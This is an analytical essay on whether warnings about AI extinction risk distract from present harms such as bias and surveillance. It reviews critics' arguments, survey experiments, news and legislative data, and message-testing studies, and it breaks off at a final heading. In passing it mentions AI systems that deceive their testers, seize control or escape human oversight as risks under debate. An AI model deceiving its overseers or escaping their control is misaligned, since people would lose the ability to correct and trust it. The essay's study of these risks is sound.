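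Bristow and colleagues list ways a company might benefit. A technology that could change the world attracts investors and talented recruits. Complicated safety rules can be too expensive for smaller competitors. Executives can also call for strict regulation of future systems while avoiding questions about surveillance and copyright today. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, were wary of industry leaders who wanted to profit from AI and also be trusted to protect people from its dangers.

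AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the effects of automated decisions, published Müller and Spielkamp's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* in September 2025. The paper argues that the risk of extinction costs a company nothing in the near term, because its profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. A rule that made the company compensate people it had harmed would reduce its profits straight away.

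The suspicion returned in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10% and said that the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this as a blunder or a marketing ploy because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. It would be strange marketing, though, and Axios compares it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

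A company's interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, and some of the people who make it have little to gain. Hinton left Google before signing the statement, and Krueger describes a time when raising the subject could damage a career. The criticism about power still holds, because an executive can sincerely fear extinction and still ask for rules that suit his own company.

### Testing the distraction argument

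Critics have mostly made these claims in newspapers and on social media, without setting out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning as a formal argument. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.) Their version has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, allows companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
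2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. Swoboda and colleagues ask of each effect whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. The right-hand column below lists evidence that would help settle each point.

| Claimed effect | What Swoboda and colleagues reply | Evidence still needed |
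|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | A way to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of ChatGPT |
| Executives dominate policy debates | They are prominent, but mainly because they were already rich and powerful | Records of whom officials met before and after the warnings |
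| Companies steer discussion to the future | There is little sign of it, and Google's head publicly called his company's biased image outputs unacceptable | A count of the subjects companies raise in private lobbying |
| Politicians write bills about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | Laws, budgets and enforcement compared with what would have happened without the warnings |

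The second premise also needs evidence. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do a lot for fairness but little to prevent an existential catastrophe. But they deny that trade-offs are the rule, and they cite earlier findings that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as warnings about extinction spread. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

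That conclusion is fair, but it is weaker than a finding that no distraction occurred. Interest in present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without the warnings. California's bills also came from only one state, whose governor had local reasons for signing some and vetoing others. Experiments can test whether a warning changes its readers' concerns, but not whether it changes how a ministry divides its staff. The evidence does count against the stronger claim that governments and the public stopped caring about present harms.

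Swoboda and colleagues are less persuasive about the British summit. They compare its emphasis on existential risk to the way climate summits put global warming before habitat loss, as one would expect of a meeting about a global problem. But biased software is a global problem too. Bristow and colleagues point out that using the word "safety" only for extinction implies that discrimination, by the police for example, is not a safety matter for the people it affects. Using the word this way at a summit on AI safety settles part of the argument in advance.

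### The claim about ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, object to the ideas behind many of the warnings. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper they traced these ideas to the early twentieth-century eugenics movement. They argued that the ideas help to explain why some people race to build AGI while warning that it could kill everyone, because those people expect AGI to bring either utopia or ruin. Gebru and Torres propose that engineers stop trying to build a machine that can do everything and instead work on systems with defined tasks, which they can test properly.

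An idea's origins can't show whether it is true. Bristow and colleagues report the reply that the term TESCREAL groups quite different beliefs together, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. They add that even the critics who use the term are unsure how many AI developers hold these views. McKibben could sign the statement without being a transhumanist, and the case for safety spending based on the value of a statistical life does not rely on any of the seven movements.

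The history is more useful as a reason to look for blind spots. Critics describe the people who work on existential risk as mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds. People with similar lives may overlook the same dangers, however impartial they try to be. Bender has argued that members of an elite are unlikely to be harmed by AI until everyone else has been. If she is right, the dangers that most worry this elite will tend to be those that threaten everyone. A government therefore has reason to consult people with different experiences before it decides what counts as a serious risk, although this doesn't make extinction less likely.

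### Who disappears into "humanity"

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so a warning about it need not mention who is worse off. Critics see this as a fault, because a statement about humanity as a whole can leave out the workers who label training data for low pay, or the countries that buy AI systems but have no say in how companies design them.

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, do not discuss the 2023 statement, but they give this objection a theoretical basis. They argue that people's idea of the worst case depends partly on what their culture means by intelligence. Someone who draws on the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, for instance, will understand intelligence differently from an American software developer. They also describe a worst case that needs no superintelligence, in which rich countries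 and companies write the rules for AI and everyone else has to accept them. For example, they cite African scholars who fear that gendered chatbots could impose new expectations on women, much as colonial rule eroded women's rights.

The organisers could answer that the signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including India, Pakistan, Brazil and the Philippines. That is some protection against a narrow outlook, although individual signatories don't represent their countries. Poorer countries also have a strong interest in preventing catastrophes, because an engineered pandemic that fell well short of extinction would probably do the most damage where hospitals are scarce. The objection is therefore more a reason to give more people a say in which risks count as extreme and what to do about them than a reason to ignore extreme risks.

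### Politics turned into arithmetic

Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, and they agree that future people matter. But they find three faults in the reasoning that usually comes with that concern.

They call the first technological determinism. If people assume that superintelligence is coming, they ask how to make it share human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it or who should decide. This fairly describes how some company leaders talk, but it doesn't fit everyone who warns of extinction. Krueger told Canada's MPs that the race is not inevitable, and suggested getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

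The second fault is false precision. A survey of researchers about human-level AI collects opinions about something that has never happened, so its probabilities don't come from repeated trials, as the chance of heads in a coin toss does. Multiplying such an opinion by trillions of future lives produces a number that looks scientific. The guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes showed that this complaint is justified. But a regulator can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate. When she sends seven inspectors to one kind of company and three to another, she has already judged the risks, and stating her estimate at least lets others challenge it.

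Their third criticism is that the reasoning only seems neutral. A calculation of expected value has no good way to include a right that nobody may violate, whatever the benefits. Putting extinction first still sounds like common sense, because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that the two sides can't cooperate as equals, because one side's method will always rank extinction above present injuries.

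The criticism is right about a method that counts 10²⁴ future lives, but not about people who count only those alive now. For them, an audit of lenders may sometimes be a better use of money than a safety test. The criticism therefore applies much more to strong longtermism than to the statement, which people could sign without making any calculation.

### What the signatories can say

Their first answer is that governments should listen when people who understand a technology say it may be extremely dangerous. But knowing how a neural network learns does not make someone an expert on how civilisations end. Swoboda and colleagues also note that Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely that one of them must be fundamentally wrong. By Price's reasoning, though, officials should investigate the danger before they know which of the two is right.

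Lazar, Howard and Narayanan drew a different lesson from the signatories' expertise. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee. If so, it made sense to give more weight to urgent harms. That reading was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to defend now, given Axios's reports that AI has become much more autonomous and much better at speeding up AI research, and that senior safety researchers speak of extinction within a decade. Narayanan has continued to resist such forecasts. In 2025 he and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread.

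The signatories can also say that nobody has to choose between addressing current harms and preventing extinction. The press release called it crucial to address the harm AI is already doing, and the center's newsletter mentioned misinformation, bias and cyberattacks alongside extinction. It also supported two proposals from AI Now, an institute that studies the technology's social effects. One would make developers legally liable for harm caused by their systems, including copyright infringement and help with a chemical weapon. The other would ensure that a human could override an AI system's decisions. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

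This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the two concerns are incompatible. It is less helpful to an official who cares about both but has only ten inspectors to assign. Endorsing a liability law is much easier for a campaigner than giving up money or staff for it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable but disagree about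 how quickly capable AI will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures.

If the same is true more widely, evidence could eventually narrow the dispute. But Koçak and colleagues studied people arguing about whether AI is dangerous, on a podcast that tends towards science and technology. People who argue about which danger deserves money may differ more in their values. Bristow and colleagues think those who stress future catastrophe mainly want to protect the greatest number of people, while those who stress present harms give priority to people who are already badly off.

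### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the statement, distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk, which might help reconcile the two sides. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken institutions and make one another worse until a society can't withstand a shock it would once have survived. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process, gradual disempowerment, in which people can lose control without any final shock.

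Müller and Spielkamp give a chain of this kind, which runs from human rights violations through democratic decline to a failure of coordination, leaving governments unable to deal with existential threats. An invented example shows how it might work:

1. A welfare agency uses software that wrongly accuses tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the courts take years to help them.
2. Many voters lose faith in judges and officials. They elect a leader who promises to sweep both aside, and he uses AI surveillance to silence journalists.
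3. The same thing happens in other countries. Their governments distrust one another and stop sharing information about disease outbreaks and AI accidents.
4. Somebody releases an engineered virus. Warnings that would once have reached other capitals in days take months, and the virus spreads everywhere.
5. Civilisation collapses, and the survivors never rebuild it.

Most of these steps are easy to imagine, but the last is much harder to believe. Suppose that each of the first three links between steps has a 30% chance of holding, and that a global disaster of this kind has a 1% chance of ending in permanent collapse. The whole path then has a probability of 0.3³ × 0.01, or about one in 3,700. The total risk could be much higher, because harms can lead to collapse by many routes and reinforce one another. But societies have recovered from terrible disasters before, so anyone who calls an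 accumulation of harms existential has to explain why they wouldn't recover from this one. Someone who warns of sudden extinction doesn't have to explain this. Müller and Spielkamp call their chain about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, though they accept that empirical research is needed to show how far longtermists have neglected such risks.

If present harms can lead to catastrophe, one could argue that it is enough to fix the ordinary failings behind them, such as careless design and weak regulation. Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument of this kind, which they call the argument from human frailty. They agree that fixing such failings would reduce many serious risks, but they see no reason why governments should do only that. They also point out that people may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. For example, an inspector could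 catch every unfair welfare decision and still not know whether a new model can deceive its testers.

Kasirzadeh's distinction therefore changes what the two sides disagree about. They no longer have to argue about whether to protect people now or people later, since the same work may do both. They can argue instead about which route to catastrophe is more likely, which is partly a matter of evidence. The distinction also changes how present harms rank against each other. Surveillance and faked election recordings rank higher because they weaken the institutions a society needs in a crisis. A hiring system that unfairly rejects a few hundred applicants ranks lower, though the case for auditing it never depended on a threat to civilisation.

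## Experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people to test whether those who had just read a few warnings about extinction cared less about biased software, misinformation and lost jobs than those who hadn't. The warnings made an AI catastrophe seem more possible to readers, and there was little sign that their other worries shrank. The paper's title is more definite than these results. Critics who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms are also partly concerned with newsrooms, funders and governments, which may behave quite differently from individual readers.

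### Three rounds of headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

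Each experiment had four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and the opening lines of the articles. One read warnings that AI could be catastrophic for humanity, another read about harms AI is causing now, and the third read about its benefits. The fourth group, the control, read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three topics would be equally well written.

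The questions covered judgements of capability, likelihood and impact. A person may believe that AI is capable of designing a deadly virus, doubt that it will do so within ten years, and still expect the impact to be terrible if it does. The first study asked only about capability, by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this wording might mix likelihood with impact, so their second study asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and, separately, how significant it would be if it occurred. The third study asked about all three judgements, partly to check the earlier results.

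The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings. P is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.01 | 0.01 |
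| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
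| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The warnings raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, clearly in the first study and less clearly in the third, whereas distraction would have lowered them. Reading about one danger from AI may make others easier to believe. But the control group read nothing about AI, so the rise could also come from being reminded of the subject.

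The exception is impact. In the second study, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, the largest change in the table. The third study found a small rise instead. It deserves more weight because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement, whereas people in the second study rated one statement of each kind, drawn at random. The third study's P value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but compatible with a small one. The unweighted average of the two studies is a fall of about 0.15, but their results differ enough to make chance alone a doubtful explanation. Half the people in the second study were British, which may have contributed to the difference.

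In the third study, people generally rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, but rated the impact of the two about equally. The scale stops at ten, which is probably part of the reason they didn't rate the impact of extinction far above that of harms such as biased software. Someone who gives mass unemployment a nine has only one point left for extinction, even if she thinks it would be thousands of times worse. The impact ratings therefore don't show how much moral weight people give to humanity's survival.

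### Why 69 hypotheses change the reading

Before collecting their data, Hoes and Gilardi registered 18 hypotheses for the first study, 27 for the second and 24 for the third. Registration stops researchers from presenting a result they found in the data as one they had predicted, but it doesn't prevent false positives. If none of the 69 effects were real and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about three or four tests would look significant. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁹, or 97%.

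Adjusted P values account for the number of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each P value by that number, so one result among 69 would need a raw P below about 0.0007 to count as significant. Hoes and Gilardi must have used a less strict method, because a raw value of 0.59 rose only to 0.71. Any such method reduces false alarms but also misses some real effects.

Adjusting P values usually makes researchers more cautious about their own claims. Here, a stricter test makes it easier to conclude that the warnings are harmless, because the effect being tested is whether they distract people. The fall in the second study had a very low raw P value and an adjusted one of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. At 0.049 the evidence would have been practically the same, but many readers would have concluded that the warnings distract people.

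Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there isn't one. To show that warnings don't reduce concern about present harms, researchers would choose the smallest fall in concern that would matter, say 0.2 points, and check whether the data rule out a fall that large. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't report a test of this kind. Based on the interval estimated above, the impact ratings would narrowly pass it in the third study but fail it in the second.

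In its summary, the article reports no "consistent evidence" that existential risk narratives systematically distract from immediate harms. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. These modest claims fit the data better than the article's title does. The experiments make a large, general loss of concern unlikely, but they don't rule out a small loss, or a larger one among some readers.

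### What five headlines can't show

Participants read for a few minutes in an online survey. Months of newspaper stories, podcasts and speeches might have a different effect, either because repetition strengthens the message or because people stop listening. The fieldwork ended in June 2024, more than two years before Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave his warning. Warnings from inside the leading companies may now affect people more strongly, and nobody can tell from these experiments whether such warnings would also affect concern about fraud or hiring.

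Another limit of the design is that it gave people extinction headlines without taking any other news away. Readers of a real newspaper may see an extinction story instead of one about unfair lending. For that case, it is more relevant to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms. The experiments included both groups, but the main results on distraction are not based on that comparison.

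Arvind Narayanan, who had argued in 2023 for giving more weight to urgent harms, responded to the article by saying that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished distraction in individual opinion, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy. He didn't think the second kind had happened either, because people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts despite being reluctant to cooperate.

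His view is a version of the argument that worries about AI are complements in the economic sense, meaning that more of one increases the other, as demand for cars increases demand for petrol. A voter who hears that AI could escape human control might more readily believe that a bank's software treats her unfairly. A ministry that hires engineers to look for dangerous capabilities could later have them examine welfare software. The rise in AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harm is some evidence for the effect on voters. The effect on ministries depends on how they divide their engineers' time.

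### The record in 2023

In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who acknowledged being closer to the people worried about existential risk looked outside the laboratory for evidence that extinction warnings distract from present harms. The researcher examined policy, internet searches, social media followings and fundraising, and used environmental politics as a parallel. The work is now mainly of historical interest, but it was an early attempt to check a claim that both sides had been making with great confidence.

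The main American policy document was President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme risks. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. Donald Trump has since rescinded the order, so it shows that one administration could address both kinds of risk in 2023 but little about the institutions that followed.

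Searches for most AI ethics organisations and campaigners were as common after the spring of 2023, when extinction was in the news, as before. But interest in AI as a whole was growing, which could have hidden a loss of interest caused by the extinction warnings. The researcher therefore estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. For ten of them, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in Emily Bender by 0.4. Interest in copyright seemed to fall by 0.3 and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1 (95% interval −0.24 to −0.02).

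The fall in searches for AI ethics is small, but it is the result closest to what critics had predicted, so the results are more mixed than a simple finding of no distraction. The estimates also assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. For example, a television interview in which Bender argued with someone who feared extinction would have increased both.

Campaigners against present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly after the extinction warnings as before, and their organisations continued to raise money. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over what period. These commitments suggest that funding did not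 collapse immediately. They may have been a reaction to the warnings, from donors who thought work on present harms needed defending.

A similar question arises about air pollution, which kills people now, and climate change, whose worst effects lie ahead. Santosh Harish has argued that climate change did not distract governments from air pollution, because rich countries turned to the climate after getting pollution under control and poor countries never forgot about pollution. His argument gives some support to the view that the two concerns are complements. But we can't tell from history whether deaths from air pollution would have fallen even faster if nobody had been working on climate change.

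### News, research and laws since then

Newspapers now give much more space to AI's dangers. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched ten years of the *Wall Street Journal* for articles containing both a term for AI and a word for risk or uncertainty. These articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with an especially sharp increase after 2022. Even if half of the 2025 articles had been about extinction, the other half would have made up about 12 times the share that all AI risks had in 2016. Coverage of extinction and of present harms could therefore both have grown, at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI.

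The search terms are broad, and some of the articles mention a risk that has nothing to do with AI. Shen also grouped the articles into topics and matched those to seven categories of AI risk. Some topics matched privacy, misinformation, misuse and socioeconomic harm, but none matched discrimination or AI system safety, the category closest to loss of control. The newspaper may well have published articles on both subjects that were too few or not distinctive enough to form a topic. Still, since neither concern stood out in a newspaper written largely for investors, the result doesn't look like one displacing the other.

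*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives a similar impression from a broader sample. It used a language model to identify and classify the harms described in online articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among American articles that reported harms, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1% misuse, 20.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% AI system safety and failures. Articles could count in several categories, and the safety category includes ordinary malfunctions, so probably well under a fifth of these articles covered extinction. The same researchers' *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 27 countries, ranks existential risk fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risk.

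Totals of media coverage can mislead because the same label may cover opposite complaints. Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, against 24.9% for left-leaning ones. In some of these articles, right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were unfair to conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. More coverage of "bias" therefore doesn't always mean more coverage of the people critics of the extinction statement had in mind.

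Both of these news studies pool almost three years of articles, so neither can show what changed after the warnings of 2023. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), an analysis of 6,006 articles for the media measurement firm CARMA, provides more recent figures. Concern about losing human oversight dominated coverage of AI's risks in 2025, but attention moved towards cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons in the first half of 2026. Bias accounted for only 3% of the objections to AI that the firm counted, compared with 13% for job losses. If extinction warnings had permanently dominated the news, one would expect the opposite trend, although the data end before the warnings of September 2026.

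There is less evidence about the effect on research. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the harms in a database of real incidents with the risks that researchers and developers list. Malicious use makes up over 22% of the recorded harms, but 17% of the risks listed by researchers and only 4% of those listed by developers. Some present harms do get too little attention from the people building AI, but this doesn't show that extinction warnings are the reason. Developers may leave fraud out of a model's documentation because they haven't thought of it, or because mentioning it would put off customers.

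*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes one way extinction talk could affect research directly. It compares a field that tries to prevent any harm from AI with one that counts only catastrophic harm from future systems as "safety". The narrower field would rank projects and choose which experts to consult by their relevance to catastrophe, so someone who studied faulty medical software could lose funding even if no one had decided that patients mattered less. This thought experiment doesn't show that such displacement has happened, but it suggests looking at how funders define the field as well as at people's level of concern.

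Legislators have left a clearer record, at least in the American states. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports that states passed 144 AI laws that year, up from 99 in 2024, and that 67 of them dealt with deepfakes. California's and New York's safety laws for frontier models were among that year's most prominent. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports another 109 by 1 July, slightly behind the previous year's pace. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), states were concentrating on particular harms, with separate bills for health care, employment and chatbots, and frontier models were one subject among several.

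It is hard to conclude from these figures that fear of extinction stopped legislatures from acting on present harms. But a count gives a short deepfake law the same weight as a frontier AI law that occupied the governor's staff for months. It also doesn't show whether states enforce these laws or have hired anyone to do so.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and side with the critics. They argue that the narrative is already shaping policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament. They also cite California's failed bill on catastrophic risk, which critics said was steering the American debate towards speculative threats. These examples show that the warnings reached powerful people, but not that those people did less about present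 harms because of them.

### How to detect displacement

If coverage of extinction and coverage of fraud both rise, that doesn't show whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT increased interest in every aspect of AI, so both could have grown even if each took space from the other. Comparing shares of coverage can also mislead. If a newspaper goes from 100 articles on present harms and 10 on extinction to 300 and 100, the share for present harms falls from 91% to 75% even though the number of articles on them has tripled.

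Whether extinction warnings reduce attention to present harms depends on how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings. The cleanest way to estimate that would be to choose at random who hears them. Suppose a campaign group briefs a random half of 100 legislators' offices on extinction. Before the briefings, each half produces 20 bills a year on present harms. In the following year, the briefed half produces 26 and the other half 30. Both numbers rose, but the difference suggests that the briefings displaced four bills. If the unbriefed half had produced only 23, the difference would instead suggest that the briefings added three bills and that the two concerns reinforce each other. A real study would need enough offices to rule out chance. It would also probably miss part of the effect, because legislators talk to one another and read the same newspapers.

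Researchers can't randomly assign exposure to a worldwide news story, but they could compare newspapers that covered a warning heavily with similar ones that hardly mentioned it, and see how each paper's reporting on present harms changed afterwards. This works only if reporting in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is a strong assumption, because editors who care about extinction may already have different interests from other editors.

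The best places to look for evidence that extinction warnings displace attention to present harms are those with a fixed capacity, where agendas and draft budgets sometimes show what officials removed to make room. At the British summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. A critic can fairly say that the first three took seats that could have gone to people studying present harms. But without the extinction warnings, the summit might not have happened at all, including the roundtable on democracy, human rights and fairness.

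## Message tests of which AI risks move people to act

Campaigns for stricter AI rules have room for only a few messages, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open which ones would get the most people to sign petitions or write to their representatives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 messages in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and found that those about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst. This result helps campaigners choose a slogan, but it is much weaker evidence that people don't care about extinction, because most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about it.

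### How the test worked

Researchers from the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They tested three messages on each of six themes to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about 3,543 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18).

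The simplest score subtracts a message's worst picks from its best picks and divides by the number of times it appeared. In an invented example where two messages each appeared 3,543 times, one with 1,200 best picks and 600 worst picks scores (1,200 − 600)/3,543, or +17%, and one with 700 best and 1,200 worst scores −14%. This method has an advantage over ratings like Hoes and Gilardi's because people can't give every message a high score.

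| Theme | Overall result | Where it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
| Children | Near the top, with little difference between messages | The same older group, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Middling | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | More worst picks than best | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More worst picks than best | People aged 35 to 44 |
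| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six |

The paper's abstract overstates the result by placing existential risk last "across all demographics". Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but not among the youngest adults.

Three sentences are also a small sample of what anyone could say on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. A better sentence about extinction might likewise have raised the average for existential risk, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme generally mattered more than the style of the message.

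### Three explanations that the test did not measure

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people cling to the views they already hold and dismiss whatever reminded them. The researchers expect the sentence "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to have this effect.

They also point out that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Someone who expects AI to improve at a steady pace will find it hard to believe that superintelligence could be only a few years away.

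Their last explanation is that people engage more with information they can relate to themselves. Losing a job is easier to imagine than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. They argue that people could relate to nuclear war in 1983, when the television film *The Day After* influenced public opinion, because millions still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

All three explanations are plausible, but the test recorded only which messages people picked. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. Some of the results also don't fit the explanations well. Weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death too, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. People without children ranked the children theme second, so personal experience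 can't fully explain the results. Many people may simply think that extinction is unlikely, or that a petition would do nothing to prevent it.

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying one thing at a time. For example, they could compare a message in which AI takes permanent control and kills everyone with one in which it takes permanent control but everyone lives. If fear of death is the obstacle, the second message should do better.

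### From a popular message to a useful law

A message with a low score may still have an effect. Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores average zero however good the messages are. Even if all 18 messages would have led people to contact their representatives, some would still have scored below zero.

Averages can also hide a committed minority, which matters because movements depend on the few people who do most of the work. Suppose a campaign shows a jobs message to 10,000 people and an extinction message to another 10,000. Nearly everyone finds the jobs message reasonable, and 100 people volunteer. Most people dislike the extinction message, but it alarms 200 into volunteering. The jobs message would score higher on average in a test like this one but recruit half as many volunteers. Trippenbach and colleagues note that early warnings of mortal danger moved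 people in the AI safety community to act, but consider those people unusual.

Picking a message in a survey takes much less effort than acting on it. The researchers' focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A campaign could find out more by randomly assigning people different messages and counting how many sign, donate or attend a meeting.

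The researchers are also campaigners, since they want the public to demand rules that would reduce catastrophic risk as well as everyday harm. They have no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to do worse, but they do have a reason to want a result that campaigns can use. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, concludes that focusing on everyday harms "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The researchers are more careful in the paper itself, where they call the route from public concern to effective rules "contingent".

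They illustrate that route with cases of teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. Public anger about these deaths could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which might later help against larger dangers. But legislators might settle for age limits on chatbots, which would not stop a model from helping someone build a pathogen.

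The jobs theme makes this problem worse. A worker who fears replacement has good reason to support retraining, unemployment insurance or a tax on automation, but none of these would stop an AI system from escaping human control. The children theme came second, scoring slightly lower than jobs, but it leads more naturally to rules about testing. A campaign that mainly aims to prevent a catastrophe might therefore do better with the children theme.

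### An hour of argument

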